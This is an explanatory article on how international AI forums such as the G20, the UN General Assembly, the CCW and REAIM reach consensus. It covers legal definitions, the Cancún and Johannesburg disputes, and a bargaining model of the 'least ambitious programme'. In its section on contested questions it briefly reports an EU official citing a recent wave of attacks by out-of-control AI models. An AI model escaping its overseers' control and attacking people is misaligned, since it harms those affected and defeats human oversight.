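# Consensus decision-making and joint statements in international AI safety forums

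## The forums, their members and the questions they dispute

Governments meet in international forums to agree on what to do about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The largest is the UN General Assembly, with 193 member states, while others are small groups such as the G7. The meetings nearly always produce a text, such as a declaration, a resolution or a statement by ministers. Several of the forums work by consensus, which means that a text passes without a vote if no participant formally objects. Others let each state choose whether to endorse a text. Either way, the drafters need the support of governments that disagree, sometimes sharply, about how dangerous AI is, whether law should constrain it, and who should do the constraining.

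On 5 February 2026, 35 of the 85 states at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed its closing declaration. The United States and China declined, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Two weeks later, both countries endorsed the statement of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) lists 86 countries and two international organisations as endorsing it.

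The procedure was the same for both texts, so it does not explain the gap. Any state could endorse either text, and neither has legal force. The two texts also drew support from many of the same governments. Both lists have grown since, and Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now names 45 endorsing states, 39 of which are also among the 90 named by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The texts differ in their subject and in how demanding they are. The A Coruña declaration invites states to carry out legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons and to keep audit trails, while the New Delhi statement mostly takes note of voluntary initiatives. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the A Coruña process, said that some states were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. But strained relations between Washington and its European allies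 also made some governments hesitate, so these two cases do not show how much the more concrete wording alone reduced support.

### Where governments meet

The table lists nine forums, and three of their names need explaining. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty whose parties meet in Geneva to restrict particular kinds of weapon. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a body of mostly rich democracies that sets policy standards. REAIM is the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, and the third was held in A Coruña.

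| Forum | Members | Which of the US, China and Russia take part | How it decides | Usual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series (Bletchley Park 2023 to New Delhi 2026) | No fixed membership; the host invites | All three endorsed the New Delhi text | Each state endorses or does not | Opt-in declaration |
| UN General Assembly | 193 states | All three | One vote per state; some decisions need two-thirds | Resolution |
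| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies, scientists and civil society | All three | Co-Chairs write the account of each session | Co-Chairs' summary |
| CCW | 128 states | All three | Consensus | Reports and mandates; now and then a protocol |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, UK, US, with the EU | US | No charter; consensus by custom | Adopted declaration |
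| G20 | 19 states, the EU and the African Union | All three | No charter; consensus by custom | Adopted declaration or ministers' statement |
| OECD with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) | OECD states; GPAI adds others, such as India and Brazil | US | Mutual agreement of all members | Recommendations and reports |
| REAIM | No fixed membership; 85 states attended in 2026 | US and China in some years | Each state endorses or does not | Opt-in declaration |
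| Network of national AI safety institutes | Testing bodies of about ten governments | US | No voting rule in its founding mission statement | Joint statements and shared test exercises |

Of these forums, the General Assembly and the CCW differ most in how they make decisions. The UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* give every member one vote, so a majority can adopt a text over the objection of any state, however large. On 26 August 2025, the Assembly adopted a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States with only the United States voting against it, according to a UN press release. But the Assembly often chooses not to vote. At the same sitting, it set up a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue through a resolution listed in the UN General Assembly record as "adopted without vote".

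The parties to the CCW decide by consensus. A UN record of their Third Review Conference, in 2006, notes that they "had not taken any decision by vote". Their expert group on autonomous weapons was also mandated to formulate the elements of a possible instrument "by consensus" (UN, 2025). One country can therefore block a proposal that all the others want, as Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) points out.

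No founding document sets out how the G7 and G20 make decisions. Members negotiate until none objects, and descriptions of the result are loose. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) describes the text that ministers issued in North Carolina in September 2026 as a consensus statement. Eastland, in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, wrote that the same ministers had agreed "unanimously". Unanimity is stricter than consensus because it requires every member's explicit agreement, not just the absence of objections. The OECD's rule falls between the two. Its founding convention of 1960 requires the mutual agreement of all members, but if a member abstains, the decision goes ahead and does not apply to that member.

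The forums also divide their work by subject. The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which created the Global Dialogue, confines it to the non-military domain. Weapons therefore fall mainly to the CCW and REAIM, though the Assembly also passes resolutions on military AI.

Alongside these forums, the United States and China have each begun to build their own groupings. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes two from that summer. In June, the United States and 34 other nations signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI at a summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Such groupings reach agreement easily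 because the states most likely to object never joined, so they provide little evidence of what divided governments can say together.

### What a forum can issue

"Joint statement" is a loose term for any text that several governments issue together. The term matters less than whose approval the text needed.

An *adopted declaration* is issued in the name of the whole forum, so every member must at least refrain from blocking it. The nine declarations that G7 leaders adopted at Évian in June 2026 and the G20 ministers' statement are of this type.

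An *opt-in declaration* needs the approval only of the states that choose to endorse it. The host settles the wording and then counts the endorsements, so the draft that the Council of the EU circulated before the New Delhi summit, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), left the number of participating countries blank. States can also join afterwards. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala did so after the New Delhi summit, according to Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). No state can veto such a text, but a host that wants many endorsements, or those of particular states, still has a reason to soften the wording.

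A *resolution* is a formal decision of the General Assembly, and it needs a majority of those voting. It can create a panel or instruct UN officials, but it can only make recommendations about the conduct of states.

Only the chair has to approve a *chair's summary*. The Global Dialogue's summary is drafted by its two Co-Chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* notes that governments do not negotiate this summary, "which reduces its political weight". Governments do negotiate what kind of output a forum may produce. A July 2025 draft (UN, 2025) provided for negotiations on a declaration of common understandings about AI, but the resolution that the Assembly adopted a month later refers to consultations and does not include the word "declaration".

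None of the four is a treaty. A treaty legally binds the states that ratify it, while a declaration is a political promise that a government can break without breaking the law. The CCW can also produce binding rules, because its protocols are themselves treaties. Existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The main dispute at its November 2026 review conference was whether to add one on autonomous weapons; the conference left the question open and gave the expert group two more years, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

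### The questions in dispute

A safety question counts as contested when participating governments hold stated positions on it that cannot both prevail. Five of them recur.

**Could AI cause catastrophic harm, and how prominent should that risk be?** At the G20 meeting in September 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, warned that AI was creating new threats. She pointed to a recent wave of attacks by out-of-control models, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser and one of the hosts, told the guests that the American message was "we want more growth and innovation around the world". These views are compatible, and Virkkunen also spoke in favour of innovation, but the two sides disagree about which should lead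 the text. Washington is not alone in its preference. The organisers of the first Global Dialogue collected over 1,500 written submissions beforehand, and Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries that lack computing power and skills) first. Most other groups ranked safety first. The military texts are more explicit about the risks than the civilian ones. The REAIM (2026) declaration lists loss of control among the risks and names artificial superintelligence, while the New Delhi statement refers to "potential security aspects".

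**Should rules be binding?** Governments have argued about this most openly over weapons. In November 2026, Brazil and six other states asked the CCW to open negotiations on a legally binding instrument, and around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters.

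**Who should test frontier models?** These are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and only a few companies build them. The dispute is partly over whether testing should be compulsory and partly over whose tests should count. Camelli and de Mooij (2026) note in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the European Union has written testing requirements into law. The EU has since delayed the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. By contrast, an American executive order of June 2026 lets developers choose whether to give the federal government up to 30 days of access before release, and expressly states that it creates no compulsory licence. Camelli and de Mooij also propose a common international evaluation framework, which regulators and the UN's scientific panel would develop together. A Chinese state research academy has invited organisations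 worldwide to pool their testing resources.

**Should a world body for AI exist?** China has proposed one, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, a role well short of regulation. Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. A year later, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that American officials would press G20 members not to establish new AI oversight bodies.

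**What does human control of weapons require?** News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. That person may not know exactly what it will strike, or when. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and on those that target people directly. The A Coruña declaration is much looser. On systems that advise commanders, it says the degree of human involvement should be "appropriate" given the context, the function and the technology. Governments have split most visibly over nuclear weapons. The 2024 REAIM text contained language on keeping humans involved in decisions to use them. The United States endorsed the text but China did not, mainly because of the nuclear language, according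 to Just Security.

### Which states count as major powers

"Major power" here means the United States, China or Russia, each of which can defeat or devalue a text by staying out. Where consensus is the rule, any participating state can defeat a text, as any of the 128 parties to the CCW can, but fewer states can devalue one. According to the UN scientific panel's first report, as summarised by Tanner and colleagues, the United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. A declaration on frontier models that both countries decline therefore leaves out about nine-tenths of that capacity, however many other states endorse it.

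Russia belongs in the group because of its armed forces and because it has been willing to oppose binding rules in Geneva, though it does not qualify on those figures. Its absence would seriously weaken a text on autonomous weapons but would probably do very little harm to one on testing frontier models, so the label slightly overstates its importance outside the military forums.

The United States, China and Russia do not always divide the same way. In 2024 the United States endorsed a military text that China refused. In Geneva in 2026, the United States and Russia both opposed the binding approach. In September 2026, according to the United States, all three countries backed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding G20 document that asks governments to avoid creating new AI regulators.

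## What it means to decide by consensus

In diplomacy, "consensus" refers to a procedure rather than to broad agreement, which is its ordinary meaning. A text can therefore pass by consensus even when several of the participating governments dislike it.

### The legal definitions

The shortest definition of consensus is "the absence of any formal objection", from Article 161 of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. The article covers decisions by the 36-member Council of the International Seabed Authority, which oversees deep-sea mining. It requires consensus for a few of them, including amendments to the treaty's part on mining. The Council's president has 14 days to find out whether any member would object. If one would, a conciliation committee of up to nine members has another 14 days to find a version that nobody will block. If the committee fails, the objector can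 still block the decision, but the committee must report the grounds for the objection.

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which has a long-standing habit of avoiding votes, uses a slightly different wording. Under a footnote to Article IX of its founding agreement, a body has decided by consensus unless a member "present at the meeting" formally objects. An absent member therefore cannot block a decision, and neither can one that objects only before or after the meeting. A single formal objection at the meeting is enough to block it. In February 2025, a handful of the 166 members blocked a request by 66 others to add an agreement on electronic commerce to the WTO's rulebook, as Van den Bossche recounts in *In search of consensus on WTO consensus decision making*.

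The main rules of the UN General Assembly deal only with voting, so the meaning of consensus there rests on practice and on the advice of UN lawyers. A note by the secretariat of the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2007), collects that advice. The lawyers repeatedly said that no authoritative definition existed, but that UN bodies generally understood consensus as adoption without a formal objection and without a vote. One of their opinions distinguishes adoption "by consensus", which suggests that delegations worked together on a text they could all accept, from adoption "without a vote", which can mean only that nobody objected, and after which delegations may not feel closely tied to the result. The choice of label does not affect a decision's legal force. The 2025 resolution that set up the UN's AI panel and Global Dialogue is labelled "without a vote", but it would be unwise to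 read much into that because many UN bodies use the two terms interchangeably.

The effect of an objection depends on whether the body can vote instead. In most UN bodies, any member can force a vote. An objector in the General Assembly can therefore prevent a text from being adopted by consensus, but the text may well still pass. WTO rules also allow a vote when consensus fails, as Steptoe's *Tensions between consensus and voting in WTO decision making* points out. In a forum that uses consensus alone, an objection blocks the decision. The CCW has worked this way, though its parties have disputed what their rules of procedure allow.

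The table sets consensus beside the other ways of producing a joint text.

| Rule | What adoption requires | Effect of one refusal | Effect of staying away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No formal objection | Stops the text | None |
| Unanimity | Every member votes or signs in favour | Stops the text | Stops the text |
| Majority vote | Enough votes in favour | One vote against | The vote does not count |
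| Opt-in declaration | The host settles a text | That state's name is missing | That state's name is missing |

Official documents do not always distinguish between the first two. Under some UN rules, a vote is unanimous if nobody votes against it, even if some members abstain. UNCITRAL's early reports sometimes used "unanimously" for decisions on which members had unresolved differences.

### What a member can do short of objecting

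UN lawyers treat a delegation as part of the consensus unless it expressly says that it is not taking part, so a government that dislikes a text can stay in the consensus by saying nothing. Marceau, Walker and Koumadoraki note in *Silence in WTO* that WTO members may also stay silent to signal a position, which leaves others to work out what it is.

A government can also stay away, or attend and announce that it is not participating. UN lawyers regard such an announcement as equivalent to absence, provided that the government does not prevent the chair from declaring a consensus.

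More often, a reluctant government allows the text to be adopted but records its disagreement. It may dissociate itself from one paragraph, or explain its position after the adoption. France did this at UNCITRAL in 1987. It did not oppose sending a draft convention on international bills of exchange to the General Assembly, but said that the draft had shortcomings that would discourage states from joining, and asked for its statement to appear in full in the report. In the view of UN lawyers, such a reservation qualifies a state's assent without undoing the consensus.

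That leaves room for argument over what has been agreed. In 1973 UNCITRAL recorded a decision on commercial arbitration as unanimous. African members later said there had been no consensus on its second paragraph, because they had entered a reservation to it. By the lawyers' definition they were probably wrong about the consensus, but UNCITRAL was also wrong to call the decision unanimous. The statements governments make when they adopt a consensus text help show how much support it has.

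### From draft to gavel

The process starts with a draft, usually from the chair, the host or a group of sponsoring states. Delegations go through it paragraph by paragraph and propose changes. Each pass through the whole text is called a reading, and a long text may need several.

Drafters put square brackets around words they cannot agree on, sometimes with rival versions side by side. A sentence might say that states "[should] [shall]" test a system before release, where "should" recommends testing and "shall" requires it. Brackets let the negotiators move on and see how much is left to settle. If some brackets remain at the end, the group can refer them to a more senior body, as UNCITRAL did in 1972 with parts of a draft convention on time limits for legal claims over international sales. Some governments replied that it was too early for a diplomatic conference on a text with such gaps,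 but the General Assembly called one anyway. A group that cannot agree may also take an indicative vote, a non-binding show of hands to find out what the majority prefers.

When few disagreements over the text remain, the chair may use a silence procedure. The chair circulates a proposed final version with a deadline, and it counts as accepted unless a member objects in time. The UN General Assembly took decisions this way in spring 2020, with at least 72 hours' notice, when the pandemic kept delegates from meeting in person. The procedure reduces the need for meetings, but a member that objects may have to act alone and at short notice, and a ministry that doesn't respond in time is counted as agreeing. A silence procedure applies the consensus rule and does not replace it. South Centre's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026) explains that the WTO could add silence procedures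 to its rules of procedure, but that these could not change the treaty's standard for consensus.

Formal adoption takes a few seconds. The chair says something like "I take it that the meeting wishes to adopt the draft", looks around the room, and brings down a gavel if nobody objects. Any delegation can stop this by objecting or, where the rules allow votes, by asking for one. Delegations then state their positions.

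The chair has more influence than the definition of consensus suggests, because the chair chooses when to call for a decision and judges whether a delegate's remarks amount to a formal objection.

### Copenhagen and Cancún

Two UN climate conferences a year apart handled objections in opposite ways. In Copenhagen in 2009, a group of leaders negotiated an accord that a few other states refused to accept, and the conference did not adopt it. *Dealing with “Consensus” at the UN Climate Talks* reports that the formal decision merely "took note" of the accord. This means the conference acknowledged that the accord existed without endorsing it.

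The next conference, in Cancún, opened with an argument about the consensus rule. One delegate wanted the option of a vote "when all else fails", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 29 November 2010* (2010). India and Saudi Arabia defended consensus as the principle that had produced the Kyoto Protocol. Bolivia also defended it, and blamed the trouble in Copenhagen on a failure to respect the multilateral process.

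Twelve days later, Bolivia alone objected to the conference's main decisions. Its ambassador, Pablo Solón, said that the text would allow 4°C of warming. He proposed that the meeting take note of it instead of adopting it, according to running notes in the Green Party of Canada's *Bolivia takes the floor. We cannot violate the rules we have agreed*. Patricia Espinosa, the Mexican foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, gavelled the decisions through and had the objection recorded. Third World Network reported that Solón then said consensus required the absence of any explicit rejection, and that Espinosa replied that consensus did not mean unanimity or give one country a veto.

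Espinosa was right that consensus does not require unanimity, but the definitions don't support her on the veto. A member was present and formally objected when the chair put the question, so there was no consensus as either the Law of the Sea Convention or the WTO agreement defines it, and UN lawyers say that any delegation can block one. But those lawyers assumed that an objector could then be outvoted. The climate parties had never agreed on rules of procedure, according to a trade news report quoted in Ecolomics International's *Cancun 2010 Analyses*, and worked by consensus because they had no alternative. If Espinosa had accepted the objection, one government would have defeated a package that more than 190 others were ready to accept. May's *CMP meeting suspended and on to COP* records a different answer from the American delegate, who said that the practice had been "closer to general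 agreement" than to consensus. That is probably the most accurate description of what happened, though it leaves open how many objectors, and which ones, it would take to defeat a general agreement.

European governments have dealt with the same problem by adopting a written exception. In January 1992 the body that is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) decided that it could act without the consent of a state responsible for "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations of its commitments on human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Diplomats call this "consensus minus one", and the other members used it that July to suspend Yugoslavia. The exception covers only political steps outside the territory of the state concerned, and a single ally of that state can block it because all the other members must still agree.

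### The G20 in Johannesburg

The United States did not attend the G20 summit that South Africa hosted on 22 and 23 November 2025. A week beforehand, the American embassy had sent a note saying "we cannot support consensus on any documents negotiated under your Presidency", according to New Vision's *South Africa rejects US opposition to G20 summit*. The United States would accept only a chair's statement that recorded the absence of consensus. A South African spokesman replied that the United States had given up its say by not attending, and that his government could not allow "coercion by absentia", according to BusinessTech's *United States sends a stern warning to South Africa*.

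Other members were uneasy. Several considered the consensus principle inviolable, and one diplomat expected the summit to end with a chair's statement, according to Daily Maverick's *US makes clear it will oppose a G20 Johannesburg leaders declaration*. Fabricius (2025) reported that the leaders' envoys, known as sherpas, still negotiated from Sunday until 8.30 on Friday morning and settled on a text. Argentina, whose president is close to Donald Trump, left the talks just before the envoys approved it.

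The leaders then adopted the declaration at the start of the summit, although G20 leaders normally do this at the end. South Africa's presidential spokesman called it "a slight change in the programme" in SAnews' *G20 Leaders' Summit adopts declaration*, but ISS Today's *On paper, it was Africa's G20* says the hosts wanted to get ahead of an Argentine rejection.

The declaration gives AI four of its 122 paragraphs. The G20 (2025) reaffirms its earlier AI principles and says that safe, secure and trustworthy AI requires governments to address matters including human rights, transparency, accountability, regulation, safety and "appropriate human oversight". It recognises the role of the UN, notes a UNESCO facility to help countries write AI policies, and welcomes a voluntary initiative to give African countries better access to computing power, skills and data. The four paragraphs do not mention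 loss of control, the testing of frontier models or binding rules. Konstantinos Komaitis, in the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, saw in the declaration a new multilateral framework for AI that was "human-centered" and "development-oriented". Neither phrase appears in the AI paragraphs, and most of what they say about safety restates older commitments. Even with the United States absent, the members did not take up the contested safety questions. They may not have wanted to, since the hosts' priorities were debt, disasters, energy and minerals.

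Two members, the United States and Argentina, did not join the declaration. The United States had refused in advance. *The Argentine Republic did not join the final document* (Argentine Foreign Ministry, 2025) gave two reasons for Argentina's refusal: the passage on the Middle East was one-sided, and the summit had broken the consensus rule by treating the declaration as adopted without the agreement of all members.

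Whether the G20 had reached consensus depends on which rule applies, and the G20 has no written one. Gu (2025) argues in *What the G20 Summit Declaration Means* that the declaration "technically fits" the usual definition, because the United States was not there to object. The WTO footnote supports him. The UN lawyers' advice supports him less, because it treats a non-participating state as absent only if that state lets the chair declare a consensus, and the United States had tried hard to stop the chair from doing so.

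Argentina is harder to classify because it attended the summit, and accounts differ on the order of events. ISS Today writes that the declaration passed "without objection" and that Argentina rejected it afterwards. New India Abroad's *G20 summit in South Africa adopts declaration despite US boycott, opposition* reports that the Argentine foreign minister said his country could not endorse the text, and that President Cyril Ramaphosa noted this and went ahead anyway. Reuters' *South Africa judges G20 summit a triumph of multilateralism despite US no-show* (2025) suggests that Argentina did not object to the others making a declaration without it, which fits either sequence. If so, Argentina stood aside, and the declaration narrowly passes the legal test. It was certainly not unanimous, although South African officials claimed it was, according to The Citizen's *‘Argentina cannot support G20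 Leaders’ Summit declaration’*.

Gu calls the result "sufficient consensus" and suggests that the practice could grow into customary international law. That seems far-fetched, because G20 declarations are not binding and this one ends by committing the group to work by consensus "with all members participating on an equal footing". The United States then took over the presidency, and Trump announced that he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit, which was closer to retaliation than to acceptance of the practice. The G20's 2026 AI principles came out of that presidency. If an absent member cannot object, a host has a reason not to invite likely objectors, and the resulting consensus will be worth less.

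### Why states choose the rule

Governments keep choosing consensus even though it is easy to obstruct. The most obvious reason is that it protects their sovereignty, since others cannot put a government's name to a commitment it rejected if it has the power to object. This appeals to small states, which expect to lose out in negotiations that powerful states dominate, and to powerful states, which do not want a majority of small ones to outvote them.

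In practice, the veto protects some members more than others. *Decision making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) observes that some members are less able than others to keep up a veto. At the Cancún climate talks, the chair overrode Bolivia within hours. At the WTO, the United States has paralysed the appeals body since 2019 by refusing to endorse new judges, and the other members have not used their right to fill the seats by vote. Governments also value their own vetoes more than those of other governments. South Africa helped block the WTO's electronic commerce agreement in February 2025 and complained of American coercion nine months later.

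Another reason to decide by consensus is legitimacy. When UNCITRAL chose to work by consensus in 1968, supporters said that rules for world trade had to be acceptable to countries with very different legal and economic systems, and that a uniform law passed by a small majority would not be very uniform. By 2007 the commission had held one formal vote in almost 40 years, on whether to reopen a decision about moving its secretariat to Vienna. Some members had warned at the start against seeking consensus at any cost, and against using it merely to satisfy a dissident minority. The UNCITRAL note also suggests that consensus may work best as the preferred method but not the only one, because if it is the only one, any participant can "hold the others to ransom".

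For AI, the most important reason to seek consensus is probably to keep the most capable states involved. A majority can adopt rules for frontier models over American or Chinese objections, but it cannot make either country follow them. The Law of the Sea Convention is a useful precedent. It called for a future review conference to seek consensus on changes to the mining system, but if five years of talks failed, three-quarters of the parties could adopt amendments, which would bind all parties once three-quarters had ratified them. The Reagan administration refused to sign the treaty, partly because the United States might be bound by amendments it had not accepted. In 1994 governments agreed to set aside that clause and other provisions that industrial countries disliked. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom then joined, but the United States still had not done so three decades later.

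## Why consensus is said to produce weak texts

The most common complaint about consensus is that the member that wants least decides how strong the text can be. Diplomats and scholars call this the lowest common denominator, or compare it to a convoy that moves at the speed of its slowest ship. The complaint is largely right when members negotiate a text in isolation, with nothing to trade and little to lose from failure, but many negotiations do not meet these conditions.

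### The law of the least ambitious programme

The argument runs as follows:

1. Each member compares the draft with the reversion outcome, which is whatever holds if the members agree on nothing. It accepts the draft only if it likes the draft at least as much.
2. Each member can block the draft.
3. The text can therefore go no further than the least willing member will accept.
4. So the text is weakest, compared with what most members want, on the questions that divide them most.

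Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist, gave the argument its best-known form, now called the law of the least ambitious programme, in a 1980 book on managing the fisheries of the North-East Atlantic. Hovi and Sprinz's *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006) quotes his conclusion that collective action "will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". He limited this to cases where all the significant parties have to agree and they consider the regulation "only on its own merits", without trading it for anything else. He also assumed that states act rationally and care only about their own gains, and acknowledged that these were simplifications.

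In 1998 Underdal narrowed the law by arguing that only pivotal parties, those an agreement cannot do without, have a real veto. Which states are pivotal depends on the subject, and even a superpower may not be. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, entered into force after the United States had repudiated it.

The argument assumes that each member can block, which is often true in practice even where the rules allow a vote. Hovi and Sprinz cite a database of environmental regimes in which the formal rules called for unanimity or consensus in 47% of cases, but members used one or the other in 79%.

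### Five states and one text

Suppose five states are negotiating a text on the testing of AI models. The text's strictness can range from 0 (no rules) to 10 (strict rules). If the talks fail, there are no rules, so the reversion outcome is 0. Each state has an ideal text, and it accepts any text that is no further from its ideal than 0 is. State A's ideal is 1, which is one unit from 0, so A accepts anything up to 2. The last column of the table shows what changes if failure is worse than having no rules.

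| State | Ideal text | Strictest text it accepts if failure means 0 | Strictest text it accepts if failure means −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| E | 9 | 10 | 10 |

Under consensus, no text stricter than 2 can pass, although four of the five states want one at least twice as strict. If they decided by majority vote, they would probably settle near 6, the middle state's ideal, because no other text could win a majority against it.

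A alone sets the ceiling of 2. Adding ten more states with ideals between 4 and 9 would not change it, but adding one with an ideal of 0.5 would lower it to 1. If every state's ideal were 6 or higher, consensus would allow a text at 10. Consensus therefore does not weaken every text, and a large forum is at a disadvantage mainly because it is more likely to include a very reluctant member.

The agreed text can also fall below the ceiling. A would prefer a text at 1, and whether it gets one depends partly on the order in which drafts are considered. Suppose there are two drafts, at 1 and at 1.8. If the chair puts the weaker draft first, the other four can block it, knowing that A will then accept 1.8 over nothing. If the chair puts the stricter draft first, A can block it, knowing that the others will then accept 1. Hovi and Sprinz make the same point with two states, and show that unanimity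 can even favour the more ambitious of two proposals if that proposal is considered last.

A host could instead issue an opt-in declaration at 7. B, C, D and E would sign it, since each prefers 7 to nothing. At 10, the host would lose B as well as A. B's signature at 7 is less certain than its preference implies, because B can enjoy any benefits of the text without taking on its obligations if C, D and E sign anyway.

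A host that wants all five signatures has to write the text at 2 or below, as it would under consensus. This may partly explain why the New Delhi statement was so mild. A weak text is therefore poor evidence that the consensus rule weakened it. The host may have wanted a long list of signatories, or the members may have wanted little, as perhaps they did on AI in Johannesburg.

### Costly failure

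So far, we have assumed that failure means carrying on without rules. It can be worse, for example if a public collapse of the talks embarrasses the governments involved or damages their relations on other matters. If failure is at −2 instead of 0, A is three units from the reversion outcome, so it accepts anything up to 4, and the consensus ceiling rises to 4.

This is one reason chairs set deadlines and invite ministers. A higher ceiling makes a stricter text possible but not certain, because the other four states also have more to lose if the talks fail. They would still accept a text at 1 to avoid a collapse, so A may be able to hold them to it if it seems more willing than they are to let the talks fail.

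### Side payments and linked issues

The ceiling also rises to 4 if the others give A something worth 2 units, such as money or a concession on another subject. They would gain much more than they give up, because moving the text from 2 to 4 brings it two units closer to the ideal of each of the other four, a total gain of 8. If they could compare and transfer these gains freely, they would even benefit from giving A 4 units in return for a text at 6, which a majority vote would probably also produce. Consensus would then affect who compensates whom more than it affects the text.

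Real payments fall well short of this. Governments cannot easily put a price on a safety rule, and paying for consent gives states a reason to exaggerate their reluctance. If B sees A receive 2 units, B may claim that its ideal is 1. Still, payments do change positions. In the 1980s, the European Community negotiated a directive on pollution from large combustion plants under unanimity, and the United Kingdom was the least willing member. According to Hovi and Sprinz, other governments compensated the countries that had sided with the British, and the United Kingdom made concessions once this had isolated it.

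Talks on catalytic converters, by contrast, stalled in the late 1980s over small cars because the group of reluctant countries was large enough to hold together. An ambitious standard became possible when the decision rule changed from unanimity to majority voting. The reluctant states on AI safety may also be too numerous or too rich to win over with incentives. Computing power and training are obvious things to offer a country that lacks them, and governments ranked such help first in the consultation before the Global Dialogue. It is harder to think of an offer that would change the American position on binding rules.

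### When the existing rules are stricter than the draft

Underdal assumed that if talks fail, each state decides for itself. That fits the first agreement on a subject, but later talks often start from an agreement that stays in force until the members change it. Consensus then protects that agreement, even if it is ambitious.

Hovi and Sprinz give the example of a European Union conference in 1996 and 1997, where the United Kingdom led a group of governments that wanted to limit the powers of the European Court of Justice. Theirs was the least ambitious programme, but it needed unanimous support and did not get it, so the Court kept its powers. Similarly, any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the economic sanctions imposed on Iraq in 1990, but once they were in force, any permanent member could block their removal.

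This gives ambitious states a reason to try for an early agreement on AI, while fewer governments have fixed positions. Acting early probably helps them less with declarations than with treaties. Each G20 presidency starts a new declaration, and a member that dislikes last year's language can try to keep it out of this year's text. A treaty protocol or standing body lasts longer, so reluctant states will take more care before accepting one.

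### Vague wording

In the model, each text has a single position on the scale, but a real sentence can be read in several ways. If a declaration calls for "appropriate" testing, A may read it as a 2 and the other four may read it as a 7. All five can then adopt it, and each can describe it at home as close to what it wanted.

This gets the text past the veto, but when the time comes to test a model, A will still do only what a 2 requires. Vague wording therefore hides the ceiling more than it raises it. It can still be useful if the members later give the words a stricter meaning, or if the text creates a working group that will. But a reader who judges a text by its strictest possible interpretation will overestimate what its members have agreed to.

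### Reluctance to object alone

A member that blocks a text has to object in front of the others and take the blame, but the argument assumes that it loses only the text. The United Kingdom retreated over combustion plants even though the payments went to its partners and not to it, which suggests that isolation matters.

Objecting alone matters more in some settings than in others. European governments negotiate with each other on dozens of subjects at once, so a lone objector can expect to need its neighbours' help soon. At a summit that meets once a year, a lone objector has less to lose. Some governments do not mind being alone. Bolivia objected alone in Cancún, and the United States cast the only vote against a General Assembly text in August 2025. In the model, embarrassment works like compensation in reverse. If objecting alone leaves A 2 units worse off, A will accept a text at 4.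 If B shares A's reluctance and objects as well, much of that loss disappears, so reluctant members have good reason to find each other early.

### Laboratory experiments on unanimity

Economists have tested in the laboratory whether people bargain differently when each of them has a veto. The idea comes from *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), in which James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that requiring more people to agree protects each of them from harmful decisions but makes decisions take more time and effort to reach. This is partly because there are more people to persuade. Buchanan and Tullock also expected each person to become harder to persuade, since someone with a veto can hold out for a better deal.

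Unanimity could instead make people agree more readily, because nobody wants to be the one who sinks a proposal. In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2013) tested which effect was stronger. Groups of three Oxford students had to divide £20. In each round, the computer picked one member's proposal, and the group voted on it. A proposal needed two votes to pass under majority rule and all three under unanimity. Each time a proposal failed, the money shrank by 10% and the group tried again. Each rule had two sessions of 12 students.

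Standard game theory implies that the first proposal should pass under both majority rule and unanimity. Under majority rule, the proposer should keep about 70% of the money and offer 30% to one other member, leaving the third with nothing. Under unanimity, the proposer should keep about 40% and offer 30% to each of the others. Miller and Vanberg found that individuals were more likely to reject offers under unanimity, which caused more delay and wasted more money. But unanimity also led to more equal divisions, and everybody received something.

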